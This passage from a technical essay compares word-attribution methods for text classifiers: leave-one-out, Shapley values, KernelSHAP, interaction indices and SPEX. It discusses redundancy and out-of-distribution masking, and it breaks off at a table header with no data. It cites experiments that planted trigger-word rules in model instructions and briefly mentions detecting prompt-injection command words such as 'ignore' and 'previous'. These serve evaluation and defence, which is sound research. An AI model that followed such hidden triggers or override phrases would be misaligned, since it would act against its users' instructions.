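An intensifier should behave much like a negation. In "terribly charismatic", "terribly" should have a negative term of its own and a larger positive term with "charismatic". Wallace and colleagues found a negative score for "terribly", which means that all the terms containing the word added up to less than zero in their network. We can't tell from the score whether the network failed to combine the two words at all or combined them too weakly.

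### Why the scores need not add up

Removing both "not" and "bad" lowers the probability by 0.30, but their scores sum to 1.10, which is more than a probability can ever change. For "superb" and "wonderful", the scores sum to 0.04 and the joint effect is 0.87. Both discrepancies have the same cause. A pair's term is part of the scores of both words, so it enters the sum twice. A three-word term enters three times, and in general

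Σ a_i = Σ |T| · m(T),

where |T| is the number of tokens in T. The effect of removing all the tokens, v(all tokens) − v(∅), contains each of these terms only once. The two totals agree if there are no interactions, or if the surplus from some interactions happens to cancel the deficit from others.

*Explanation of Prediction Models with ExplainPrediction* (Robnik-Šikonja, 2018) gives an example in which a single interaction produces the whole effect. The class depends on whether the number of ones among three attributes is odd or even, and a fourth attribute is irrelevant. A perfect model gives the correct class a probability of 1 when it has all three values. If any of the three is hidden, the other two provide no information about the class, and the probability falls to 0.5. Each of the three attributes therefore scores 0.5, and the fourth scores zero. This ranking is correct, but the scores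 sum to 1.5 even though the three attributes together raise the probability by only 0.5, because the sum counts the three-way interaction term of 0.5 once for each attribute.

Converting the scores to percentages by dividing each by the total would make matters worse, because "bad" would get credit for 36% of a favourable classification. "Superb" and "wonderful" would get a sensible-looking 50% each, but so would two words that hardly affected the output.

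A high sum can reveal that words interact. Removing words can't lower a probability by more than its value on the full text, so if effects were additive, the scores of "not" and "bad" could sum to at most 0.80. Since they sum to 1.10, the words must interact. A low sum could mean either that the words are redundant or that they don't interact. Running the classifier once more with all the words removed would show whether the scores add up to the total effect. Even if they do, interactions may have cancelled out, and an empty text is unlike anything that most classifiers saw in training.

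Four made-up cases show that very different classifiers can produce the same scores. Each case involves two words, and the rest of the text stays in place.

| Case | Neither word | First only | Second only | Both | Pair's term | Score of each word | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either word is enough | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | −0.83 | 0.02 | 0.87 |
| Two minor words | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
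| Only the pair has an effect | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.80 | +0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Two separate effects | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.70 |

The first two cases differ only in the classifier's output when both words are deleted, and so do the last two. Leave-one-out never runs the classifier on text missing both words, so it can't distinguish redundant words from unimportant ones, or words that work only together from words with strong separate effects.

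### A test with planted rules

It is hard to measure how often this puts the wrong words at the top of a ranking, because with ordinary text nobody knows for certain which words a classifier relied on. Delaunay got around this by deciding in advance which words should matter. He generated 86 routine medical notes to which the models normally gave a probability below 0.02 of being "immediate", the most urgent category. He then added a rule to the instructions telling the model to rate a note as immediate if it contained certain code words, such as "velvet" or "cobalt". These words have no medical meaning, so any effect they have must come from the rule. The explanation methods could remove words from the note but not from the instructions.

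The rule had a single trigger word in 16 cases, and in another 8 the trigger appeared in capitals. In 16 cases either of two words was enough, and in 12 any of three. These notes contained all of the trigger words. Another 16 cases required both of two words. The last 18 notes contained one real trigger and a decoy that the instructions mentioned but that had no effect. Delaunay asked the models two separate questions about each case, a choice among three levels of urgency and a yes-or-no question about immediate care.

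He tested the explanations on four models with 0.8 to 9 billion parameters: Tev1-0.8B and Tev1-4B from Together AI, Nimble-9B from Bespoke Labs, and Clef-Flash-9B from Cloudflare. All four derive from the Qwen3.5 family. The smallest followed the planted rules only 34% of the time, and the others between 88% and 94%. The explanations mattered only when the model followed the rules, since otherwise the code words weren't the true cause of the output.

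For a note with g triggers, Delaunay calculated what share of the g highest-scoring words were triggers. For comparison, he did the same with a random ranking.

| Rule | Evaluations | Leave-one-out | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trigger | 22 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| One trigger, in capitals | 20 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| One trigger and a decoy | 24 | 0.958 | 0.000 |
| Either of two words | 28 | 0.714 | 0.000 |
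| Any of three words | 28 | 0.643 | 0.405 |
| Both of two words | 26 | 1.000 | 0.231 |

With one trigger word, removing it lowered the probability of "immediate" from about 0.98 to below 0.01, so leave-one-out found it easily. With two interchangeable triggers, removing one left the probability between 0.97 and 0.999, and leave-one-out missed 16 of the 56 triggers. With three, it missed 30 of 84. A Shapley-based method found all the triggers in the same evaluations.

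A perfect OR gives every interchangeable trigger a score of zero. Leave-one-out does better than that would suggest, because a real classifier's probability still shifts slightly when one trigger is removed. A trigger whose removal lowers the probability by 0.01 comes first if removing any other word lowers it by less. Delaunay's measure counts that trigger as found, although its score can't have been much above 0.03 and would be almost invisible on a coloured display. The figures of 0.714 and 0.643 therefore make the scores look better than they are. Switching to log-odds wouldn't have improved these figures, because it leaves the order of the signed scores within a text unchanged.

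The exact figures deserve little weight. The samples are small, and they are not independent because the same note can appear with several related models and with both questions. The table also covers only part of the usable data. Its six groups contain 148 evaluations, but the models followed the planted rules about 530 times, judging by their rates of obedience. The random ranking's result jumps from 0 with two interchangeable triggers to 0.405 with three, which suggests that it is a poor estimate of chance performance. The drop for interchangeable triggers is still believable, because deleting one trigger should change little when another remains.

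Leave-one-out found every trigger word when the rule required both words. Removing either word breaks the rule and drops the probability to nearly zero, so both words get a score close to 1. Delaunay's statement elsewhere in the paper that the method fails to capture conjunctive (AND) interactions therefore needs qualifying.

However, a user can't tell from the scores that the rule was an AND. A careful user could infer that the words interact somehow, because two separate effects near 1 would add up to more than a probability can be. But both words would also score close to 1 if the rule were to rate the note as immediate when it contained both words or neither, since removing one word would again send the probability to zero. Only a text without either word would distinguish the two rules. With less extreme outputs, such as those in the last two rows of the table of made-up cases, a user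 can't even tell from the scores that the words interact.

Delaunay also tested the methods on emergency-room notes he generated from templates, without any planted rule. The note with the blood pressure of 68/40 describes a woman who has been seizing continuously and is also in shock, with cold, clammy skin. The smallest model gave a probability of 0.968, and leave-one-out scored "seizing" at 0.20, "40" at 0.05 and "68" at 0.02. "Clammy" wasn't in the top five, although the other methods he tried ranked it third. Delaunay attributes the low scores for the signs of shock to redundancy, since the seizure alone keeps the probability high.

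Over the whole set of notes, though, leave-one-out was better than the other methods at picking words from the sentences that described the patient's dangerous symptoms. About 55% of its top words came from those sentences, compared with 48 to 52% for LIME and the Shapley-based methods and about 33% for a random ranking. Delaunay's explanation is that most notes contain only one or two such sentences, so deleting a key word directly weakens the evidence. The notes are also only a few sentences long, leaving little room for the repetition that hides important words in longer texts.

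## How to find the interactions, and what it costs

Guessing an interaction and testing it takes the fewest classifier runs. An auditor who suspects that an applicant lost points for her maternity leave and her women's football club can delete both phrases and run the classifier once more. If the output jumps, though neither deletion alone moved it, the two phrases are redundant. Few interactions are this easy to guess, and a wider search takes from a few hundred to tens of thousands of runs per text.

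### Phrases and pairs

A simple search deletes each run of neighbouring words up to a certain length in turn. A text of 100 words has 490 runs of one to five words. This search would catch the interaction in "not bad" but miss one between "superb" and "wonderful" if they were in different sentences.

A large joint effect doesn't prove an interaction, since two words with separate effects also do more together than either does alone. The pair test subtracts the separate effects. With N for the set of all tokens, it computes

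v(N) − v(N without i) − v(N without j) + v(N without both).

The result is zero if the effect of i is the same with and without j. For "superb" and "wonderful" it is −0.83, which indicates redundancy, and for "not" and "bad" it is +0.80. Leave-one-out has already produced the first three outputs, so each pair needs only one new run. But 100 words form 4,950 pairs, so testing them all takes 5,051 runs in total, fifty times as many as leave-one-out alone.

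Testing only the words with high leave-one-out scores misses redundant words, because their scores are low. The structure of the task can give a safer shortlist of pairs to test. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, discusses a fact-checking model that compares a claim with a piece of evidence. Highlighting the name "Rodney" doesn't show that the verdict depends on the name appearing in both places. The interesting pairs here have one word in the claim and one in the evidence. With a claim of 10 words and evidence of 30, that means testing 300 pairs instead of all 780.

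The pair test fails when a third word is also sufficient. In the earlier example of three synonyms, such as "superb", "wonderful" and "brilliant", any one of them raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.95. For any two of these words the test gives 0.95 − 0.95 − 0.95 + 0.95 = 0, because the third word keeps the probability at 0.95 in all four texts. The test sums the decomposition's terms for every group that contains both words, and here the pair's −0.85 cancels the triple's +0.85. Testing triples as well would require another 161,700 deletions for a text of 100 words, and would still fail if there were a fourth synonym.

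### Smallest sets that change the class

In *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications* (2014), David Martens and Foster Provost look for a minimal set of words whose removal changes the predicted class, meaning that removing only some of those words does not change it.

With a cut-off at 0.5, "superb" and "wonderful" together form one such set. If the classifier needed both words for a positive label, there would be two sets of one word each. The number and size of the sets can therefore distinguish an OR from an AND. "Not bad" also has two sets of one word, because removing either word makes the review negative.

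These explanations are easy to check, since anyone can delete the words and rerun the classifier. They also need only the label, which helps with services that don't return probabilities. But a set doesn't show the effect of words that change the probability without changing the class. For example, a word whose removal lowers the probability from 0.97 to 0.55 does not qualify on its own.

Trying every set of five words out of 100 would take 75 million runs, so a practical search is greedy. It deletes the word with the highest leave-one-out score, scores the remaining words again, and repeats until the class changes. For "superb" and "wonderful" in a text of 100 words, the search takes 101 runs in the first round and 99 in the second. Deleting the first of the two words raises the other's score from 0.02 to 0.85.

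The greedy search can work poorly on the three synonyms because every word scores zero at the start, so it may begin by deleting irrelevant words. A second pass can then put the deleted words back one at a time, leaving each in the text unless it restores the original class. The final set of deleted words is minimal in the sense that putting any one of them back would restore the original class, but a smaller set may exist elsewhere in the text.

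### Shapley values

The Shapley value deals with redundancy by averaging a word's effect over all orders of adding the words. Whichever of "superb" and "wonderful" comes first adds 0.85, and the second adds 0.02. Each word comes first in half of the orders, so each gets 0.435. With three synonyms, each gets 0.283, whereas leave-one-out gives each zero.

In "not bad", adding "not" first changes the probability by −0.10, and adding it second changes it by +0.70, so its value is the average, 0.30. Adding "bad" first changes the probability by −0.40, and adding it second changes it by +0.40, so its value is 0. The two values add up to the joint effect of 0.30, as they should. Still, 0 is an odd score for "bad", because an irrelevant word also gets 0, while removing "bad" turns the review negative.

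Single-word Shapley values also can't distinguish an OR from an AND, as two made-up classifiers show.

| | Either word is enough | Both words are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Probability with neither word | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Probability with one word | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| Probability with both words | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Leave-one-out score of each word | 0.02 | 0.87 |
| Shapley value of each word | 0.435 | 0.435 |
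| Pair's interaction term | −0.83 | +0.87 |

Averaging over orders only divides the total of 0.87 among the words, and two words with identical roles must get equal shares. Delaunay makes the same point about his planted rules.

Leave-one-out does separate the two classifiers, so comparing its scores with the Shapley values is useful. With two words, the leave-one-out score minus the Shapley value is exactly half of the pair's interaction term. A word whose Shapley value is far above its leave-one-out score is mainly redundant with other words, and one whose Shapley value is far below it mainly works together with other words. The comparison doesn't show which other words are involved.

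### Estimating the values from samples

LIME and KernelSHAP, the two best-known sampling methods, run the classifier on only some of the possible versions of a text. They create each version by deleting a random group of words, then fit a linear formula to the classifier's outputs. The formula has one coefficient per word, which is used as that word's score.

The two methods weight the sampled texts differently. LIME gives more weight to texts that are close to the original. KernelSHAP gives a text with k of its M words left the weight

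(M − 1) / (C(M,k) · k · (M − k)),

where C(M,k) is the number of ways to choose k words out of M. With this weighting, fitting the formula to all the subsets would yield the Shapley values exactly. In a text of 20 words, a version with one word missing gets a weight of 0.05 and a version with ten missing gets about one millionth. There are 184,756 versions of the second kind, though, so as a group they still have about a fifth of the influence of the twenty versions with one word missing.

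The weights seem to matter in practice. In Delaunay's planted-rule test, KernelSHAP, the Shapley-based method, found all the interchangeable triggers. LIME found 89% of them when either of two was enough, but only 57% when any of three was enough, which is worse than the 64% for leave-one-out. This is probably because the output changes only when all three triggers are missing. That happens in one text out of eight if each word has an even chance of deletion, and LIME gives those texts little weight because they are far from the original.

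Sampling also adds noise. Delaunay used at most 512 versions of each text. To check whether the rankings were stable, he doubled the sample to 1,024 for ten texts, and between 82 and 84% of the words in KernelSHAP's top fifth stayed there. About one in six top words therefore depended on which versions were sampled, and the ranking from the larger sample is also an estimate. Leave-one-out has no sampling error if the classifier always returns the same output for the same text.

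The time needed depends on the model and how it returns its answers. Delaunay reports that an explanation from 512 versions takes 1.3 to 3.2 seconds with fast decision models, which output class probabilities directly, and about 15 seconds with an 8-billion-parameter chat model that returns token probabilities. The same explanation takes between 4 and 41 minutes if that chat model writes out its answers.

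### Interaction indices

An interaction index scores a group of words together instead of dividing the group's effect among its members. For a pair, it averages the difference from the pair test over many contexts, where a context is a selection of the other words. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of these indices, which differ in how they weight the contexts. The Shapley interaction index gives the same total weight to each context size. The Banzhaf index gives the same weight to each context, so in a long text most of the weight goes to contexts with about half the words.

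The averaging solves the problem of the third synonym. The difference for "superb" and "wonderful" is −0.85 without "brilliant" and 0 with it, so the Shapley interaction index, which averages the two, is −0.425. The negative sign correctly indicates redundancy, whereas the pair test returned zero.

ArchDetect, an earlier method, averages over only two contexts, one with all the other words present and one with all of them absent. For the three synonyms, this also gives −0.425. ArchDetect needs about twice as many runs as the pair test.

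Delaunay compared the pair test, an ArchDetect-style average and the Shapley interaction index on his planted rules. He considered only the top-ranked words of each note to limit the work to 64 runs. The table shows how often each method fully recovered the rule, with the right words and the right sign (negative for an OR and positive for an AND).

| Planted rule | Method | In probabilities | In log-odds |
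|---|---|---|---|
| Either of two words | Pair test | 78.6% | 89.3% |
| | ArchDetect-style | 82.1% | 100% |
| | Shapley interaction index | 82.1% | 100% |
| Any of three words | Pair test | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| | ArchDetect-style | 53.6% | 89.3% |
| | Shapley interaction index | 57.1% | 89.3% |
| Both of two words | Pair test | 96.0% | 92.0% |
| | ArchDetect-style | 100% | 92.0% |
| | Shapley interaction index | 100% | 92.0% |

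The pair test recovered the three-word OR in one evaluation out of 28. It often ranked pairs of triggers at the top, but it got the sign right only 61% of the time. Using log-odds can't help, because all four texts in the test still contain a trigger, so the test never measures the classifier's output without one.

For the Shapley interaction index, switching from probabilities to log-odds raised recovery of the three-word OR from 57.1% to 89.3%. Delaunay attributes this gain to the removal of saturation. That can't fully explain it, because a perfect three-word OR already has a clearly negative index in probabilities, as the synonyms show. The difference must come from how these models depart from a perfect OR. Log-odds did slightly worse for the AND rule because they magnify small fluctuations near a probability of zero. Both scales use the same runs, so there is no reason to compute only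 one.

With only 26 to 28 evaluations per rule, a gap of a few percentage points isn't meaningful. The gap between 3.6% and 57.1% is too wide to dismiss, and it matches what the arithmetic predicts. In practice, the shortlist is a weak point because an index can only find interactions among the words on it. The shortlist should therefore come from a method that ranks redundant words highly, such as KernelSHAP.

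*Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution* (2020), by Jin, Wei and colleagues, describes another way to vary the context, called "sampling and occlusion". The method replaces the words around a phrase with words from a language model, measures the effect of masking the phrase, and averages over many replacements. It aims to give the phrase a score that doesn't depend on the words next to it. If "wonderful" is close to "superb", most replacements might remove it, and the score of "superb" would rise from 0.02 towards 0.85.

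The sampling has two weaknesses. It covers only a window around the phrase, so a synonym at the other end of the review stays in place. The language model also generates words that fit the phrase, so next to "superb" it may well produce more praise. The method also takes considerable computation. A text of 100 words has 490 short phrases, so with 20 samples per phrase and two runs per sample, the method takes 19,600 runs of the classifier, plus those of the language model.

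### Searching long texts

Computing an index for every group of up to five words is impractical in a long text, because even 100 words form about 79 million such groups. SPEX, the method that Kang and colleagues applied to "never fails", avoids listing them all by assuming that interactions are sparse. Under this assumption, only a few groups have a large effect, and these groups are small, usually with fewer than five words.

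SPEX uses Fourier coefficients instead of the terms m(T). To get a group's coefficient, we take the average output over all texts that keep an even number of the group's words, subtract the average over all texts that keep an odd number, and halve the result. For "superb" and "wonderful", that is half of 0.535 − 0.95, or about −0.21. Kang and colleagues prefer these coefficients because they don't magnify small errors in the outputs, as computing m(T) can.

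The method fixes in advance which words to mask in each run, using patterns from error-correcting codes. Such codes let a receiver reconstruct a message in which some bits arrived wrong. In SPEX, the message is the list of words in an important group:

1. A first batch of runs sorts the coefficients of all possible groups into 256 bins and adds up those in the same bin. If few coefficients are large, most of the bins that contain a large one contain only one.
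2. Further runs with shifted masks change the sign of that coefficient in a pattern that depends on the group's words. Decoding the pattern reveals the words.
3. SPEX subtracts the groups it has found and searches the remainder again, which can expose groups that shared a bin with a larger one.

The number of runs grows only with the logarithm of the text's length. It is about 20,000 for 100 words and, by the paper's formula, about 30,000 for 1,000 words.

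Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on 160 film reviews and two question-answering datasets. They measured how well the groups it found predicted the model's output on 10,000 randomly masked versions of each text. On long inputs, SPEX did up to 20% better than methods with one score per word. On short inputs, it did about as well as methods that list every group, which quickly become too slow as texts get longer. Because the masked versions were missing about half their words, a high score doesn't necessarily mean the predictions are accurate when only a few words are removed from the text a user wants explained.

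In one case study, Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people, and asked whether it is true that you should not pull the lever. The model wrongly answered "false" 92.1% of the time. SHAP attributed the error mostly to the two occurrences of "trolley", while SPEX found a harmful interaction among "pulling", "lever" and both occurrences of "trolley". Kang and colleagues suggest that the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle. The four-word interaction fits that explanation better than "trolley" alone does, but doesn't prove it.

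*Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026), a study of how fine-tuning changes language models, offers some independent support for sparsity, since it also found that only a small fraction of interactions are large. It adds that a small set of salient words is often enough, but this applies to the overall distribution of interactions during training. A user explaining one decision could still miss the group of words that mattered.

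Heavy redundancy breaks the sparsity assumption. If any one of ten words is enough to produce a probability of 0.95, the effect spreads over 1,023 groups of words with a coefficient of about 0.0008 each, which would be hard to distinguish from noise. Random masking would remove all ten words in only one of every 1,024 texts on average. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that SPEX can fail without sparsity, and that 20,000 runs may be too many for slow or expensive models.

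*Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) objects that SPEX has been tested on only a handful of datasets. It also points out that in one of them, the human annotations SPEX was supposed to match were flat lists of relevant passages, which don't record how the passages combine. Agreement with such a list shows that SPEX found the right passages, but not that it found the right interaction between them.

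Two successors need less computation. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, noticed that important groups tend to contain smaller important groups. In their samples, when a group ranked among the most important, so did more than 80% of the groups made by removing one word from it. They therefore mask random words, train a set of small decision trees to predict the model's outputs, and extract the interactions from the trees. ProxySPEX needed about a tenth as many model runs as SPEX to make equally accurate predictions.

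Even at a tenth of the runs, Butler and colleagues used between about 4,000 and 37,000 per review for film reviews of 256 to 512 words. Their trees also depend on smaller groups providing evidence of the larger ones. The odd-or-even rule in Robnik-Šikonja's example provides none, because the output is uninformative until all three attributes are known, so the trees could easily miss it.

Thies and colleagues object that ProxySPEX describes the trees rather than the model they imitate. Their method, ProxySHAP, also trains trees, but it can then estimate the interactions in the trees' errors and add them as a correction. They tested it on 54 datasets, including text, tables and images. With few runs of the model, it estimated the chosen index more accurately than ProxySPEX. With many runs, it was more accurate than KernelSHAP-IQ, a regression method.

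The correction is less useful for text because its possible error grows with the number of words and the size of the groups. Thies and colleagues recommend it mainly for fewer than 30 inputs. For triples in a text of 100 words, their rule of thumb would require far more than 10,000 runs, and without the correction the user has to rely on the trees alone.

### What the extra runs bought on ordinary texts

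Planted ORs are the worst case for leave-one-out, and ordinary texts may contain few ORs. Delaunay also compared the methods on 100 texts without planted rules, using the smallest of his models. Some were the emergency-room notes described earlier, and the others were sentence pairs for which the model had to judge whether the first implied the second. Comprehensiveness is how far the probability falls after deleting the top-ranked words. The last two columns give the share of top-ranked words that fall in the passages that ought to matter, meaning the sentences with the clinical warning signs or the words that at least two annotators highlighted.

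| Texts and question | Comprehensiveness, leave-one-out | Comprehensiveness, KernelSHAP | Share in marked passages, leave-one-out | Share in marked passages, KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, multiple choice | 0.591 | 0.658 | 0.591 | 0.565 |
| Sentence pairs, yes or no | 0.466 | 0.563 | 0.583 | 0.527 |
| Emergency notes, multiple choice | 0.433 | 0.453 | 0.551 | 0.483 |
| Emergency notes, yes or no | 0.382 | 0.422 | 0.561 | 0.487 |

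KernelSHAP leads in every row on comprehensiveness and trails in every row on the marked passages. LIME shows the same pattern.

Neither result settles which scores are better. Comprehensiveness here is an average over deleting between 1% and 50% of the words. When only one word is deleted, no method can beat leave-one-out, because its top word is by definition the one whose removal lowers the probability most. KernelSHAP's lead must therefore come from larger deletions, which favour it because it fits its scores to texts with many words missing. The marked passages test plausibility more than faithfulness, since the model may have relied on other words.

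Delaunay claims that the sampling methods were consistently more faithful than leave-one-out, but his figures are more mixed. When he added words to an empty text in order of rank and tracked the probability, leave-one-out did best on both questions about the sentence pairs. It also did best in a separate test on prompt injections, which are inputs that try to override a model's instructions. Of its top words, 33% were typical command words such as "ignore" and "previous", compared with 9% for KernelSHAP and 23% for its log-odds version.

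### When to pay for them

For a text of 100 words, the approximate costs are as follows.

| Method | Runs of the classifier |
|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 101 |
| Greedy search for a smallest set of two words | 200 |
| All phrases of up to five words | 491 |
| KernelSHAP, at the sample size Delaunay used | 512 |
| Pair test on all pairs | 5,051 |
| ProxySPEX | 2,000 |
| SPEX | 20,000 |

For a short text with one or two pieces of evidence, leave-one-out is usually enough. On the ordinary texts above, using five times as many runs didn't produce clearly better rankings. Someone who only wants to see which words to reconsider in a draft would gain little from an interaction index.

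Extra runs are most worthwhile when the classifier is confident but every word scores near zero. This is the typical sign of redundancy, although a classifier that favours the class regardless of the text would produce it too. Deleting the ten or so most relevant-looking words all at once takes one run and often distinguishes the two cases. If the output drops sharply, KernelSHAP can rank the words, and an interaction index over the top six takes at most 64 more runs. The whole sequence takes fewer than 700 runs, far fewer than testing every pair, and it can handle redundancy among three synonyms.

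If the scores add up to more than the probability itself, some of the words must interact, which is another reason to test for interactions. For a short text, the pair test is a sensible next step. It fails when a third word provides the same evidence, but such redundancy makes scores too low, not too high.

Methods such as ProxySPEX make sense for long documents where the evidence is scattered and nobody can suggest a shortlist of sentences to test, provided the model is cheap to run. If a hosted model charges for every call, it is usually better to score sentences first and then look for interactions among the few that matter.

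An auditor who wants to show that a classifier doesn't rely on the applicant's sex needs the most caution. Low leave-one-out scores are not enough, and low Shapley values from 512 samples are better evidence but still not proof. The most direct check is to delete every passage that reveals the applicant's sex, all at once, and compare the outputs before and after. That takes a single run, but somebody has to read the letter to find the passages.

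## Why a text with a word missing can mislead the classifier

Every leave-one-out score compares the classifier's output on the original text with its output on an altered text that nobody wrote. If the classifier handles the altered text badly, the score can mislead, even if no words interact. Training gives us reason to expect sensible outputs on texts like those in the training data, but much less reason to expect them on other kinds of text, which are called out-of-distribution inputs. Some models are trained first on general text and then on labelled examples. For these models, *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) counts only the labelled examples as training data. By that definition, a review with a mask symbol in it is out-of-distribution for a BERT classifier, although BERT's original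 training consisted largely of masked sentences.

### Unknown symbols, broken grammar and changed meaning

*Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of a score caused by an unfamiliar symbol. A sentiment classifier gives "It's also, clearly, great fun" a probability of 0.979 for the positive class. Replacing the second comma with the padding symbol, which software normally uses to fill up short texts to a common length, lowers the probability to 0.890. The comma's score is therefore 0.089, or 1.75 in log-odds, which suggests that the comma makes the sentence more positive. Replacing the comma with the word "a" instead gives a probability of 0.977 and a score of only 0.002. The classifier evidently barely needs the comma, and most of the drop is a reaction to the padding symbol. The explanation is misleading because anyone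 who looks at the coloured text will take the score to measure the comma's effect.

Deleting the word avoids strange symbols but can break the grammar. *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (Harbecke and Alt, 2020) gives the example of a classifier that treats ungrammatical text as a sign of a negative review. It correctly rates "It's a masterpiece" as positive, but deleting "masterpiece" leaves "It's a", which it rates as negative mainly because the sentence is broken. Suppose it gives the full sentence a 0.95 probability of being positive and any broken version 0.25. Each word whose removal breaks the sentence then scores 0.70, so "a" looks as important as "masterpiece". In a negative review, broken grammar supports the label the classifier has already chosen, so even the words that express the criticism can score near zero.

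These scores correctly predict how the classifier's output would change if a writer left out a word by mistake. They are wrong as a guide to which words express an opinion, which is what most people want from a review with its words coloured by score.

A deletion can also leave a fluent text with a different meaning, as when "not a bad film" becomes "a bad film". Phrases like "a bad film" are common in film reviews, so the shortened text may not be out-of-distribution, and the score for "not" should reflect the large drop in probability. But when a word is replaced instead of deleted, a change of meaning can make the score wrong. If "not" replaces the comma in Kim and colleagues' sentence, the text becomes "clearly not great fun" and the probability falls to 0.457. The comma would then get a score of 0.522 because of a word that wasn't in the review.

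### Does a drop in the output mix two effects?

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) argue that a drop in accuracy after removing part of the input is ambiguous, because the classifier may have lost information or the altered input may be unlike its training data. In their experiment on photographs, an image classifier was right 76.68% of the time on ordinary pictures, but 0.5% of the time after they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with a fixed colour. New networks trained from scratch on pictures altered in the same way were right 63.53% of the time. The remaining pixels therefore held enough information for fairly good accuracy, but the original classifier couldn't use it.

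Hooker and colleagues' other experiment is less convincing. They generated data with 16 features, only four of which depended on the label, and fitted a linear model. Blanking out the other twelve features quickly reduced the model's accuracy, while a model refitted to the altered data kept its accuracy until they began removing the four informative features. They conclude that removal without retraining makes useless features look important. In their formula, though, a large random disturbance affects all 16 features, and a linear model can use the twelve to estimate this disturbance and subtract it from the other four. The trained model can therefore rely on features that carry no information about the label on their own, and an explanation of that model should give them a nonzero score.

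Hase and colleagues object to the idea of a mixture. They argue that there is no doubt about why a trained model's output fell, because only the input changed. A model familiar with the altered text would have been trained on different data, and so would be a different model. This is a sound objection to using retrained networks to explain an existing one. Hooker and colleagues' new networks may well rely on pixels that the original ignored, so the 63-point gap doesn't measure exactly how much of the original's failure came from unfamiliarity.

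But the reply goes too far, because we can change what replaces a word without retraining the classifier or using a second one. In Kim and colleagues' example, a comma's score falls from 0.089 to 0.002 when the comma is replaced with "a" instead of the padding symbol. It therefore makes sense to ask, for a single classifier, how much of a drop is due to the padding symbol, although one substitute word can't answer that precisely.

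### A classifier that never learned the mask symbol

Hase and colleagues distrust such scores for a different reason. They call them "socially misaligned", Jacovi and Goldberg's term for explanations that communicate something other than what people expect. People expect a word's score to show what the model has learned to treat as evidence for a class. On unfamiliar inputs, the score also depends on the random seed, which sets a network's starting weights and the order of its training examples, and on the model prior, meaning the model's tendencies before it learns from the task's data.

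One example is a BERT classifier that learns the sentiment of single words from a dictionary. To explain its output for "superb", the user replaces the word with the mask symbol. The input had only one word, so the classifier now gets the mask symbol alone, as it does when the user explains its output for "decent" or "dreadful". Every score is therefore the output for the word minus the same constant, the output for the mask symbol. The dictionary has no entry for that symbol, so the training data never determined the constant.

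Suppose two developers train this classifier with different seeds. For each word in the dictionary, both versions give the same probability of "positive", but for the mask symbol, one gives 0.30 and the other 0.80.

| Word | Probability of "positive", both versions | Score if the mask gives 0.30 | Score if the mask gives 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| superb | 0.95 | +0.65 | +0.15 |
| decent | 0.60 | +0.30 | −0.20 |
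| dreadful | 0.05 | −0.25 | −0.75 |

"Decent" supports the positive class in one version and opposes it in the other, although the two versions behave identically on every word they were built to classify. The words have the same order by signed score in both columns because all the scores shift by the same amount. In a longer text, even the order could change, because masking each word produces a different unfamiliar text, and the output for each text may be off by a different amount.

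The example is extreme because masking the only word leaves the classifier nothing familiar. In a review of twenty words, nineteen remain after each removal, and what the classifier has learned about them should limit how far its output drifts. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that seeds also affect outputs on ordinary texts. However, training data pushes models with different seeds towards the same answer on familiar texts, but not for the mask symbol.

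An explanation of a bank's deployed classifier should reveal any quirk caused by the seed that affects real applications, because customers have to live with it. The classifier's output for a lone mask symbol doesn't affect any real application, because no customer will submit that input.

### Should an explanation cover any input?

Some researchers defend leave-one-out because they think an explanation should reflect what the model does, however odd the input. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) argue this in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, using a model that answers questions about a paragraph. The paragraph says where two American football teams trained, and the question is "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" The model marks the correct answer, Stanford University, with a probability of 0.90 for its first word and 0.89 for its last. Without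 "Broncos", the question no longer identifies a team, but the model gives the same answer with probabilities of 0.92 and 0.88. Leave-one-out would therefore not highlight "Broncos". Feng and colleagues blame the model rather than the method, because the missing highlight exposes the problem.

Harbecke and Alt, by contrast, think users should test text models only on inputs that are likely to occur, because a model's behaviour on other inputs may have nothing to do with the decision being explained.

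The defence is strongest for deletion, because people do leave out words, and a model that confidently answers an incomplete question may mislead the person who typed it. It is much weaker for mask and padding symbols, which only software inserts. Even for "Broncos", the low score has two possible explanations. The model may have ignored the name in the full question, perhaps because "practiced" stands next to "Stanford University" in the paragraph. Or it may have used the name in the full question and relied on "practice" only once the name was removed. The score is the same in both cases, though only the first would be a fault in how the model answers normal questions.

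### Input reduction

Leave-one-out stops after one removal, so it can miss similar behaviour that begins only after several words have gone. Feng and colleagues looked for it with a procedure called input reduction:

1. Score every word and delete the one with the lowest score.
2. Score the remaining words again and delete the lowest once more.
3. Continue until the next deletion would change the model's prediction, and keep the last version before that point.

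The words that survive can be ones that seem unimportant. "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" shrank to "did", yet the model still gave the correct answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. Reduced questions averaged 2.27 words on SQuAD, a set of questions about paragraphs, and 2.30 words on a set of questions about photographs. On SNLI, where a model decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither, the second sentence shrank to an average of 1.5 words.

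Feng and colleagues gave people the original and reduced versions of 200 examples per task that the models had classified correctly. Reduction keeps the prediction the same, so the models were also right on every reduced version.

| Task | People's accuracy, original | People's accuracy, reduced |
|---|---|---|
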